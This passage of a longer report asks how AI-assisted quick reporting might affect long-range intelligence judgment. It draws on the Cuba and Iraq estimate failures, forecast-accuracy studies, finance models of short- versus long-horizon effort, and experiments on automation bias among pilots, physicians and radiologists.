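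The best evidence for slow expertise comes from other work on Iraq. Kerr and colleagues judged that the agencies' assessments of what would happen after Saddam fell were largely accurate, including how Iraq's ethnic and tribal factions would react. Analysts had little hard information on these questions, but they had regional knowledge built up over years. The comparison is suggestive at most, because an analyst who understands a country's social divisions may still have no way to find out about a secret weapons program.

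### Cuba in 1962

Forty years earlier, the agencies had made a famous mistake with a dedicated staff and a reasonable amount of time. Soviet arms deliveries to Cuba rose steeply in the summer of 1962. In a special estimate of September 19, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), the agencies judged that the Soviet Union valued its position in Cuba primarily for political advantages and that the buildup was meant to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They considered whether the Soviets might install medium-range or intermediate-range ballistic missiles, and decided that this would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". Photographs taken on October 14 showed that the Soviets were installing such missiles.

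Sherman Kent, who ran the Board of National Estimates, defended the work two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). The staff had worked faster than usual but far from frantically, he wrote, and the draft had passed through at least eight stages of review. The difficulty was a lack of evidence. The CIA's inspector general later found that eight of more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba over six months could relate to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of those should have made analysts stop, but none had arrived by September 19. The estimators therefore reasoned from the Soviet Union's record of caution. They missed the decision, Kent wrote, because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

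Kent's defense is partly convincing. Analysts could not weigh reports that had not arrived, and it took new photographs, not more reflection, to correct the estimate. But John McCone, the CIA's director, had suspected before the estimate came out that missiles were on the way, so the idea was already available. Smith, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a later reassessment on the CIA's website, calls the judgment flawed and credits Kent's article with highlighting many pitfalls of analysis.

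The Cuban case also shows how daily reporting can compensate for a mistaken estimate. In Kent's time the agencies produced 50 to 80 estimates a year and about 10,000 current items. They could not reopen an estimate for every new report, so new reports on Cuba went straight to officials as current intelligence. Without it, those officials would have had a mistaken four-week-old estimate and nothing newer to check it against.

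Analysts underestimated the threat from Cuba in 1962 because they assumed a cautious opponent, and overestimated the threat from Iraq in 2002 because they assumed a deceitful one. Kent had warned against the second mistake too. He argued that a "worst case" estimate protects its author from blame, but that readers either stop listening or panic and choose a drastically wrong policy. In 2002, with American troops likely to face whatever weapons Iraq had, analysts leaned toward the worst case and did not say so in the NIE.

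### How often long-range forecasts are right

Investigators study disasters, so cases like these cannot show how often estimates go wrong. Measuring that requires scoring many forecasts, including routine ones. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian strategic intelligence unit, covering March 2005 to December 2011. The unit's analysts had given numerical probabilities, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Subject experts then determined what had happened.

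About 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of even odds. Mandel and Barnes also calculated a Brier score, which penalizes misplaced confidence. For each forecast, one takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages the results:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The Canadian average was 0.074. Someone who always forecast the overall rate at which events in the set happened would have scored 0.240.

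The analysts' calibration was good but imperfect. Their stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points on a standard measure, mostly because they were underconfident. When Mandel and Barnes treated a stated 75 percent as 90 percent, and adjusted the other levels similarly, the gap fell to under 5 points. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy, whereas the Iraq judgments were overconfident. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, which partly supports the worry about the agencies' inexperienced staff in the 2000s.

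The results do not seem to depend on the forecasts that Mandel and Barnes left out. About 20 percent of the numerical forecasts were too vague for a clear verdict, and about 16 percent of all forecasts had no number because they used words like "could". The Brier score stayed below 0.10 when either group was included with middling values.

The study's forecasts did not look very far ahead, however. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that 59 percent looked less than six months ahead and 96 percent less than a year. Hardly any looked as far ahead as the two-year estimate on Tavora. Tetlock's earlier research often asked political experts to forecast five years or more ahead, and they did much worse. The Canadian questions may also have been easy, since over half of the forecasts had nearly perfect scores and the experts rated difficulty after they knew the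 outcomes. The Brier score also treats a false alarm and a missed catastrophe as equally bad. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of an analyst who is wrong only once, about the Third World War, and who would still score well.

In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) later tested the objection about easy questions by examining 3,622 forecasts. They could score 2,013 of these by converting words such as "likely" into numbers. They again found that the forecasts were very well calibrated but underconfident, and the prominent key judgments did as well as the rest. This makes it less likely that easy questions inflated the results, but it does not show how well analysts forecast over longer periods.

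A smaller American study is consistent with this. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, scored 144 forecasts from ten documents, eight by private firms and two by the National Intelligence Council. Readers first estimated the probability implied by each forecast's wording, and other experts judged the outcomes without seeing the forecasts. Of 34 events with an implied probability of about 80 percent, 28 happened. Most of the documents came from companies without secret sources, so the result applies only loosely to the agencies.

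### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares analysis produced quickly with analysis produced slowly, and no published study appears to have done so directly. The closest comparison is in the Mandel and Barnes data, where forecasts for the next six months were no better or worse at separating events from nonevents than forecasts for six months to about a year ahead. But that comparison didn't measure how long analysts spent on each forecast, and short-range forecasts aren't necessarily produced faster.

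*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared analysts' reports with a prediction market, in which many people bet on outcomes. A commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, disputes the study's result and objects to how it turned the reports' wording into probabilities. After reading the reports, the people who assigned those probabilities also made their own forecasts, which were slightly more accurate than the market's.

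A proper test would give the same questions to two similar groups of analysts, allow one group a day and the other a month, and score their answers. Agencies could do this cheaply, but they rarely score their forecasts. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations do not know how accurate they are because they do not track it. Lehner and colleagues often heard analysts object that scoring is impossible or undesirable. One of the better objections is that a warning may prompt leaders to prevent the event it predicted, which makes a useful forecast look wrong.

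Careful case studies would help where scores are missing, but there are also too few of those. In the foreword to Cooper's 2005 study, Fritz Ermarth, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, wrote that an adequate body of studies of both successes and failures did not exist. The claim that daily reporting damages judgment is therefore supported by a plausible mechanism and one well-documented case in which daily reporting made an error look more certain, but nobody has measured the size of any such effect.

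### Leaders who ignore or bend analysis

A rival explanation is that leaders ignore sound analysis or push analysts toward the conclusions they want. If this explains most bad decisions, the balance between quick and slow work matters much less.

According to Kerr and colleagues, policymakers accepted the mistaken technical analysis of Iraq's weapons and paid little attention to the accurate analysis of Iraq after Saddam.

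Whether leaders distorted the weapons analysis is more controversial. The WMD Commission questioned the analysts closely and found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment. The CIA's ombudsman reached the same conclusion. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) had already argued that it "strains credulity" to think analysts felt no pressure, partly because political appointees at the Pentagon had set up their own intelligence operation, reportedly out of dislike for the professionals' caveats. The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* also treats politicization as central to the case. The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'* reported that, according to Silberman, the commission had no authority to consider how policymakers used the intelligence they received.

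Analysts' denials that they bent to pressure are weak evidence, because few people would admit to changing a judgment to please a superior, and some might not notice that they had. The commission recorded that the Department of Energy "did not want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. But pressure did not always work. Officials asked repeatedly about links between Saddam and al-Qaeda, and the agencies held to their view that the two had no operational relationship. On weapons, analysts and leaders already agreed, so pressure would have changed little, though it may have made analysts less inclined to check their assumptions.

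The two explanations can also work together. An official who keeps asking about one threat will get many daily items about it, even without requesting a particular answer. Political interest then affects how much is reported, which affects how certain everyone feels.

The 2026 campaign against Iran has revived the argument about blame. In *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, O'Neill (2026) argues that the failure at each stage lay in the president's decisions, not with the agencies. People who call it an intelligence failure need to show that the agencies gave no warning of an important consequence, or gave one too vague to use. The Strait of Hormuz is an obvious case to check. If leaders had a clear warning about it and went ahead anyway, O'Neill is right, and better estimates would probably have changed little.

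The CIA's leaders and their critics both complain of politicization but mean different things by it. The CIA (2026) says that on February 20, 2026, Director John Ratcliffe ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised for poor analytic standards and a lack of political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them from hundreds written over the previous decade, and an internal review under Deputy Director Michael Ellis agreed. The agency released three with redactions: a 2015 paper on pressure against LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, a 2020 paper on contraceptive shortages during the pandemic, and a 2021 paper on women in white violent extremism. Ratcliffe argued that an agency must correct the record when it finds bias.

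In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) attributes the political danger to the administration's own conduct. Curlee argues that intelligence officers are learning from a campaign of firings and revoked security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs.

An agency should withdraw biased work, and the commission criticized the CIA for being too slow to admit its errors over Iraq. But the February announcement alleges bias and poor method in the 19 products and identifies no forecast that turned out wrong, and outsiders cannot assess the 16 that remain unreleased. The board that selected the 19 also advises the president, which makes it an awkward judge of political independence. Curlee's concern is also hard to measure because nobody can count the reports that analysts decided not to write.

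If Curlee is right, the firings will also make it harder to measure how AI affects the CIA's judgment. Analysts are getting their AI co-workers during the same years, so a fall in accuracy could come from either change.

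## When quick information becomes cheap

Nobody has measured how making short reports easier to produce affects an intelligence agency's long-range judgment, but economists can study a close substitute in finance. Stock analysts forecast company profits months and years ahead, and the companies later publish the real figures, so economists can check whether easier access to short-term information has changed the quality of forecasts at each time horizon. They have also built models of when such information leads people to put less effort into slow work. The models' results differ, and the reasons are useful for thinking about an agency.

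### An office with 40 hours a week

Suppose an office that follows Tavora has 40 hours of analysts' time a week. It is equally good at quick items and deep research, so it spends 20 hours on each. AI then makes quick work four times as productive but doesn't speed up deep research. The office could use the time saved to do more research, or it could write far more quick items.

Let h_quick and h_deep be the hours spent on each kind of work, and let a and b be the productivity of an hour. Both a and b start at 1, and AI raises a to 4. Assume that doubling the work of either kind halves its error. An office that wants the smallest total error then minimizes

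1/(a·h_quick) + 1/(b·h_deep)

At the best split, one more hour would remove the same amount of error from either kind of work. An extra hour removes about 1/(a·h_quick²) from quick work and about 1/(b·h_deep²) from deep work. Setting these equal gives

h_deep / h_quick = √(a/b) = √4 = 2

Deep research gets twice as many hours as quick work, so it rises to 26.7 hours and quick work falls to 13.3.

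Now suppose managers reward output instead, with a little less credit for each additional unit. The office maximizes

√(a·h_quick) + √(b·h_deep)

An extra hour adds ½√(a/h_quick) to the reward if it goes to quick work and ½√(b/h_deep) if it goes to deep work. These are equal when

h_quick / h_deep = a/b = 4

Quick work rises to 32 hours and deep work falls to 8.

| | Before AI | With AI, minimizing error | With AI, maximizing reward |
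|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of quick work | 20 | 13.3 | 32 |
| Hours of deep work | 20 | 26.7 | 8 |
| Units of quick work | 20 | 53.3 | 128 |
| Units of deep work | 20 | 26.7 | 8 |
| Total error | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.133 |

The office that maximizes reward has improved by 58 percent on its managers' measure, but its total error is a third higher than before it had AI.

The two offices differ in how fast the value of an extra quick item falls as items pile up. If an office still spends 20 hours on quick work, AI quadruples the number of items it produces. For the office minimizing error, an extra item is then worth a sixteenth of what it was, so an hour that yields four of them is worth a quarter of what it was. For the office maximizing reward, an extra item is still worth half as much as before, so the hour is worth twice as much. If the value of an extra item fell to exactly a quarter, the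 hour would be worth the same as before and the office would still spend 20 hours. Whether AI crowds out deep work therefore depends on whether extra quick output keeps earning a reward.

The numbers are invented, and real offices don't plan their weeks by solving equations. But the example suggests checking whether the hundredth item on Tavora helps its author's career nearly as much as the tenth. American agencies in the early 2000s often rewarded analysts for the number of pieces they wrote, which puts them closer to the 32-hour office, and analysts at the time did report spending fewer hours on long-term work.

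### When the early signal arrives first

Quick information can also make slow information less valuable to the people who would use it. Dugast and Foucault study this in a stock market in *Data abundance and asset price informativeness* (2018). Filtering noise out of data takes time, so traders can get rough signals before precise ones. On April 23, 2013, for example, a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index immediately lost about 1 percent, then recovered within three minutes once the report proved false.

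Dugast and Foucault's 2017 working version models an asset that will turn out to be worth either 1 or 0, with equal chances, so its price starts at 0.5. Traders can first buy a raw signal, which gives the asset's true value with probability θ (theta) and is otherwise a coin flip. Later they can buy a processed signal, which reveals whether the raw one was real or noise. Producing each signal has a fixed cost, but copies are free, and competition keeps the sellers from making a profit.

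When the raw signal gets cheaper, more traders buy it, and their trades are more likely to move the price early. Take θ = 0.75 and a favorable raw signal. If the market learns of the signal, the price goes to 0.875. Someone who then buys the processed signal will find, three times in four, that the raw signal was real, and can buy for 0.875 an asset worth 1. One time in four it was noise, and the trader can sell for 0.875 an asset worth 0.5 on average. Leaving aside the trader's own effect on the price, the expected gain is

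0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.1875

If the price had stayed at 0.5, the trader would have gained 0.5 three times in four and nothing otherwise, or 0.375 on average. The early price movement has halved the average gain from careful work.

A worse raw signal has the opposite effect. With θ = 0.2, the expected gain is 0.16 if the price has moved and 0.10 if it has not. The early movement takes 0.02 off the profit from real signals but adds 0.08 from correcting other people's mistakes. So cheap early information is most likely to weaken the demand for careful analysis when that information is fairly good. This counts somewhat against the view that the danger lies mainly in AI's errors.

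For a single trader, the effect changes direction at θ = 0.5. In a whole market it changes at a lower value, because the seller of the processed signal needs enough buyers to cover its cost, and as those buyers compete, the profit from correcting a price shrinks especially fast. Dugast and Foucault prove that a cheaper raw signal always reduces demand for the processed one if θ is above (√2 − 1)/√2, or about 0.29. Below that level, demand for the processed signal rises only if the raw signal is cheap enough and the processed one expensive enough to produce, and otherwise it falls.

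A cheaper raw signal never makes the early price less accurate, but it makes the later price less accurate if the processed signal costs little enough to produce. At higher costs, the later price can become more or less accurate. The market for the processed signal can also disappear abruptly. In one of the paper's examples, demand for the processed signal shrinks gradually as the raw signal gets cheaper, then drops to zero because the remaining profit no longer covers the cost of producing it.

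These results are theoretical, and the evidence Dugast and Foucault mention is only suggestive. One study found that prices were less informative about future earnings where algorithmic traders were more active. Another found that American stock prices had become less informative overall over time, but more informative for the large companies in the S&P 500.

### The horizon effect

In *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*, Dessaint, Foucault and Fresard (2024) study individual forecasters instead of prices. They focus on alternative data, which is useful information about a company that the company does not publish itself, such as satellite images of its parking lots, card payment records or social media posts. Such data can show how a retailer's current quarter is going but reveal little about a product it will launch in three years. In the slides *Alternative Data and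 Forecasting Horizon*, Foucault counts 26 academic papers that use alternative data to predict sales, earnings or stock returns, none of which found any predictive power beyond one year.

The full model and the figures below come from the July 2021 working version by Dessaint and colleagues. An analyst has to forecast a company's earnings in the near and the distant future, where

long-term earnings = β × short-term earnings + a separate part

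The shared part comes from the business the company already has, and the separate part from its opportunities to grow. The analyst puts effort z_short into learning about the shared part and z_long into the separate part. The effort costs

F + k·z_short² + n·z_long² + m·z_short·z_long

F is the fixed cost of getting to know the company. The last term is the cost of multitasking, since hard work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. The analyst wants to minimize forecast errors after allowing for this cost, and so adds effort of each kind until another unit is no longer worth it:

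2k·z_short + m·z_long = value of a unit of short-term effort

2n·z_long + m·z_short = value of a unit of long-term effort

For example, if k, n and m all equal 1 and both values equal 60, the analyst puts 20 units of effort into each task. If alternative data make short-term information cheaper and k falls to 0.75, short-term effort rises to 30 and long-term effort falls to 15. Without the multitasking cost, long-term effort would not change.

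This result differs from the 40-hour example, in which an office that minimized error moved its hours to deep research, because extra quick work has a different effect. In that example, each extra unit of quick work removes less error than the one before, whereas in Dessaint and colleagues' model it always removes the same amount and only the burden of effort increases. Wanting to be accurate is therefore not enough to protect long-range work. Neglecting the distant future somewhat is the best choice for the analyst in this model, given how much weight the analyst gives it, but it is a problem if readers would have given it more.

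A long-term forecast can hold up even when less effort goes into it, because better knowledge of the part it shares with the short-term forecast improves both. It gets worse only if β is low enough or multitasking is hard enough. In the illustration, if a unit of effort removes the same amount of error from either task, β has to be below about 0.7. For an analyst of Tavora, daily figures on foreign reserves improve the two-year estimate to the extent that reserves drive politics, but they don't help predict what the generals will do.

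### Measuring forecasts by distance

To test the model, Dessaint and colleagues scored each analyst's forecasts for every day and horizon. They took the companies the analyst covered and compared the forecasts with the earnings the companies later reported, both as a share of assets. The score is R², the percentage of the variation in actual earnings across those companies that the forecasts explain. A perfect forecaster scores 100 and a useless one 0. Unlike the average error, R² does not get worse just because a recession makes earnings vary more or because an analyst is equally optimistic about every company.

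The data cover American companies from 1983 to 2017 and yield nearly 66 million scores for 14,379 analysts. The average R² was about 80 percent for forecasts less than a year ahead and about 31 percent for those more than four years ahead.

They ran two tests. The first tracked R² over time, as the number of alternative data providers grew from almost none to more than 400. The second used StockTwits, a social network where investors post short messages about stocks. The table gives both results in percentage points. The StockTwits column shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in an analyst's exposure to the site, controlling for the kinds of companies covered.

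| Forecast distance | Average R², 1983–1992 | Change over 1993–2017 | Effect of StockTwits exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 74.7 | +11.5 | +0.53 to +0.61 |
| 1 to 2 years | 55.0 | +9.4 | No clear effect |
| 2 to 3 years | 47.9 | No clear change | −1.01 to −1.23 |
| 3 to 4 years | 44.3 | −11.5 | −1.55 to −1.92 (all beyond 3 years) |
| 4 to 5 years | 42.6 | −20.0 | −1.55 to −1.92 (all beyond 3 years) |

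The changes over time are large, but much else happened in those 25 years, including new American rules on company disclosure in 2000. Dessaint and colleagues don't treat the trend as proof of a cause. StockTwits gives a better test because it spread unevenly. The first message in their data dates from July 2009, and some companies attracted a large following early, others late or never. Users' ratings predicted a company's growth in the current and following financial year but not after that, so the site mostly offered short-term information. Analysts also seem to have used it, since they were more likely to issue a new forecast after activity about a company rose, even on days without other news.

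People post more when there is news, and the news itself changes forecasts, so the economists used two measures that barely respond to news instead of simply counting messages. The first is the number of users who have put an analyst's companies on their watchlists. Users usually choose these companies when they join and seldom change them, so the number grows mainly because the site does. The second multiplies the total number of messages on the site by each company's usual share of them. Neither measure tracked the flow of company news from traditional sources. The comparison covers 2005 to 2017 and accounts for permanent differences between analysts and for anything that affected all of them on a given day.

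R² rose for near forecasts and fell for distant ones as analysts' exposure to StockTwits increased, with no clear change at one year. Dessaint and colleagues interpret this as analysts shifting effort from distant forecasts to near ones. If StockTwits had simply made analysts better or worse, R² would have moved in the same direction at every horizon.

Two further results fit the model. The tilt toward the short term was stronger for analysts who covered more companies, and so had more tasks, and weaker where earnings in one period were a good guide to earnings in the next. The main results also held among analysts whose list of companies never changed, among analysts and companies with forecasts for both the near and distant future, and after allowing for trading volume.

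### How much weight the result can bear

The StockTwits effect is well supported but small. R² normally falls by 16.66 points for each extra year of distance, and a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure increases the drop to 17.52. The changes of 11.5 and 20 points in the long-run trend are several times larger than any StockTwits effect. StockTwits was only one of hundreds of sources, so their combined effect could be much greater, but the study can't show that the others worked the same way.

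Dessaint and colleagues also did not observe how analysts spent their time. They inferred the shift in effort from the scores, which other things could change. R² allows for how much earnings vary between companies, but not for how much of that variation was predictable. If the distant prospects of companies that became popular on StockTwits also became harder to predict, long-term R² would fall even if analysts worked just as hard on them. The result for analysts who cover many companies makes this less likely, since there is no obvious reason why unpredictable companies would affect busy analysts more. A change in analysts' pay or career incentives could also have shifted their focus to the short term, but to explain the results, it would have had to follow the spread of StockTwits from company to company.

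Whatever its cause, a loss of long-term information seems to affect companies' investment decisions. In a follow-up study, Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard found that when investors' long-term information improves, companies with long-term projects invest more, especially if their managers care a lot about the current stock price. This suggests that such companies would invest less if long-term information got worse.

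### The case that more data always helps

Dugast and Foucault (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in a later paper, *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance*. In their model, abundant data always makes prices more informative, even when it leads some investors to search less carefully.

In the 2023 working version of Dugast and Foucault's paper, investors divide their money between experts, whose skill is fixed, and data miners, who search for a formula that predicts an asset's value. Each round of searching has a cost and produces a formula of random quality. A data miner stops after finding one that meets a chosen standard. New data improve the best available formula, so data miners have reason to keep looking. But those who find excellent formulas trade on them heavily, which pushes the price closer to the asset's true value and leaves less profit for everyone else. Once data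 are abundant enough, this second effect outweighs the first, and data miners lower their standards. Investors then move money back to experts, including less skilled ones.

Prices still become more accurate, because the improvement in the best formulas outweighs the effect of the lower standards. The model also treats new data and cheaper searching separately, although people often group them together. When searching gets cheaper, for example because computers are faster, data miners always raise their standards.

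In an earlier draft of *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance*, abundant data could make prices less informative because finding a useful formula took more attempts on average, as if useless data had been added along with the useful. In the later version, a higher ceiling on quality makes each attempt more likely to succeed. The right assumption presumably varies by field. Receiving twice as many intercepts from Tavora may improve an agency's chance of catching the generals' conversation, or it may only double the amount the agency has to read.

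The optimistic result does not refute the horizon effect. The 2025 model has a single asset with a single payoff date, so its investors never have to choose between the near and the distant future. They also all trade at the same time, so no rough signal can reach the market before a careful one. A stock price combines expectations about many years, and Foucault notes that it could become more or less accurate overall if near-term forecasts improve while long-term ones get worse. A two-year estimate has no near-term component to offset the less accurate long-term forecast.

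### From markets to agencies

Like the stock analysts, the staff of an intelligence office have limited time, cover several subjects, and find it tiring to switch between a morning deadline and a long study. The finding about busy analysts seems especially likely to carry over, because someone who follows four countries will probably fall back on the daily news from each. Early reports can also reduce the demand for later ones. If the ambassador to Tavora has already advised Washington based on Monday's item, a more careful study on Friday is worth less to the embassy, even if it's better.

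In markets, however, people can profit from correcting errors. When the fake report of explosions drove stocks down, anyone who knew better could make money by buying. In Dugast and Foucault's 2018 model, this profit sustains demand for careful work when quick information is poor. An agency has no equivalent reward, and an analyst who shows that a year of items on Tavora all came from one source embarrasses several colleagues and may get little thanks. The CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reports until after the invasion of Iraq. So poor quick information could crowd out careful work in an agency even where it would encourage such work in a market.

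Stock analysts also have a personal reason to be right. Dessaint and colleagues cite research showing that more accurate analysts are more likely to be promoted. Yet their long-term forecasts still got worse. Most intelligence organizations don't track how accurate their analysts are, so those analysts have less protection against the same decline. It seems reasonable to expect a larger effect in intelligence agencies, though nobody has tested this.

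An agency's director, however, can pay for research on Tavora that no official has requested, whereas in the model, the market stops producing careful signals once buyers won't cover their cost. An agency can also give short-term and long-term work to different people. Dessaint and colleagues showed that a bank might reject this split because both people would have to get to know the company, which can cost more than the split saves. A large agency can more easily afford the duplication, although separate units for long-term work have tended to lose their staff to daily work. AI might make the split cheaper by helping newcomers learn a country's history quickly.

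The comparison is weakest on the technology. Alternative data are mostly about the present, while a language model can summarize twenty years of Tavora's budgets as readily as this morning's cables, so it may make deep work easier too. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) offers some early evidence from stock analysts who used an AI platform from the data company FactSet. In the first quarter of 2024, their reports drew on about two more text sources and covered nearly three more topics about the company, relative to the comparison group. They also discussed more topics about the industry and the wider economy, and used more forecasting methods. That looks more like broader research than a retreat to the latest news. But a machine can easily add sources and topics, so these increases do not show that the analysts' long-term forecasts improved. Testing that would require scoring short-term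 and long-term forecasts separately, as Dessaint and colleagues did for the years before generative AI.

The 40-hour office gives a rough idea of how much help deep work would need. If AI makes quick and deep work each four times as productive, the office goes back to spending 20 hours on each, whether it minimizes error or maximizes reward, and everything improves. If quick work becomes four times as productive, deep work has to become only about 1.7 times as productive for the office that maximizes reward to do as much of it as before. That office would spend only about 12 hours a week on deep work but get as much done as it used to in 20. With a smaller gain in deep work, it would get less done.

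## How people judge when a machine has already answered

An office can save hours with AI, use them for deep research and still make worse judgments if its analysts accept the AI's mistakes. Suppose the morning file on Tavora contains an AI-written draft, with a forecast that the finance minister will survive the banking crisis, and a cable reporting that the minister's family flew abroad on Sunday. An analyst who starts from the draft may form a view before reading the cable, which they would probably have read first if they had started from a blank page.

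This happens partly because people who already have an answer have less reason to look closely at the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey put attention at the center of their 2010 review of such errors, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. An analyst who does read the cable may still start from the machine's answer and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The analyst is then weighing the cable against an existing conclusion rather than using it to form one, and may accept a family holiday as a sufficient explanation. False memories can make this worse. In *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots flew simulated flights with faulty automation and were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

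Analysts may also come to believe that the machine, or whoever tested and approved it, is responsible for checking the answer.

Psychologists divide the errors caused by automation bias into commission, such as keeping the draft's line on the minister despite the cable, and omission, such as failing to report a meeting of Tavora's generals because the system raised no alert. Omissions are probably harder to catch in review, because an editor who checks every sentence of a draft still won't see what the draft left out.

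### A flight simulator in the 1990s

In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka measured both errors in an experiment with 80 students. Each student flew eight short simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong directions on another six.

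| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 94% correct | 82% correct |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 59% noticed | 97% noticed |
| 6 on which the aid gave wrong directions | 35% resisted the advice | No advice to resist |
| All 100 | 89% correct | 84% correct |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the missed events as a warning about cockpit design, although an airline that looked only at the last row would have bought the aid.

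The students underrated the aid, estimating on average that it gave correct directions about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. They still followed most of its bad advice, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load" responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it often gave wrong directions made fewer. They answered these questions after the flights, so some may have chosen answers that explained their mistakes.

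The participants were students pressing buttons for course credit, which is very different from being an analyst with a week to write. But students with and without the aid faced the same events, so the experiment shows that the aid itself made people less watchful.

### The arithmetic of relying on a machine

A simple formula shows how an aid can raise average accuracy while making people worse at catching its errors. Let the machine be right with probability p. The reader accepts its right answers at rate a and its wrong answers at rate b. After rejecting an answer, the reader judges alone and is right with probability q. Their joint accuracy is

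p[a + (1 − a)q] + (1 − p)(1 − b)q

The first part covers cases the machine gets right. The reader either accepts the answer or rejects it but then reaches the same answer independently. In the second part, the machine is wrong, and the reader has to reject its answer and find the right one.

Take p = 0.9, a = 0.95, b = 0.7 and q = 0.7. Joint accuracy is then

0.9 × 0.985 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.9075

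The reader's accuracy rises from 70 percent alone to about 91 percent with the machine. But on the cases the machine gets wrong, the reader's accuracy falls from 70 percent to 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percent. The table compares this trusting reader with two others who use the same machine.

| Reader | Accepts right answers (a) | Accepts wrong answers (b) | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the machine is wrong |
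|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | – | 70% | 70% |
| Trusting | 95% | 70% | 91% | 21% |
| Suspicious | 50% | 10% | 83% | 63% |
| Discerning | 95% | 20% | 94% | 56% |

When the machine is wrong, the suspicious reader is right three times as often as the trusting reader, but loses more by rejecting good advice. An agency should want the discerning reader. That reader's overall accuracy is barely different from the trusting reader's, so a manager who tracks only the average could easily promote the wrong person.

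The machine alone would have scored 90 percent, so the trusting reader adds less than a percentage point. In 1,000 cases, this reader corrects 21 of the machine's 100 mistakes but changes about 14 of its 900 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of about seven right answers.

Checking a machine's answers gets harder as the machine improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose the machine improves to 99 percent accuracy and the reader responds by accepting 95 percent of its wrong answers. Overall accuracy rises to about 98 percent, much higher than before, but the machine still makes ten mistakes in 1,000 cases, and the reader can expect to correct fewer than one of them.

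That may be worthwhile if the remaining mistakes are scattered among minor items, but in intelligence they may not be. A model trained on how events usually go seems most likely to fail when an event breaks the pattern, as the Soviet missiles in Cuba did. Intelligence agencies exist largely to warn of such events. The reader will probably find these cases hard too. If q drops to 0.4 on them, the trusting reader gets only 12 percent of them right.

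The formula leaves out errors of omission, because it covers only questions the machine has answered. It also assumes that a reader who rejects a wrong answer then judges as well as someone who never saw it, but anchoring makes that doubtful.

### Doctors with flawed advice

Much of the recent evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where researchers can write cases with known diagnoses and plant errors in the machine's advice. Diagnosis somewhat resembles intelligence analysis, since the evidence is incomplete and several explanations may fit it.

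*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

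Physicians offered unaltered AI advice scored 84.9 percent for the quality of their reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was correct 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group. If the second group's lower reasoning score came entirely from the three cases with flawed advice, those physicians scored about 62 percent on those cases. Physicians could choose whether to use the advice, and about 70 percent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

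The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show that flawed advice was worse than none. It also included no untrained physicians, so the training may have helped, but not enough. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less here because the errors were planted, which made the trial more a test of the physicians than of the model.

The damage was greater in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Under the formula, these figures imply that the inexperienced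 radiologists accepted about 75 percent of the wrong suggestions and the very experienced ones about 45 percent.

Experience therefore helped a good deal, which is a concern for an agency that gives its AI tools mostly to junior staff. But the suggestions were simulated and were wrong more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the exact rates may not apply in ordinary practice.

### When the machine cites its sources

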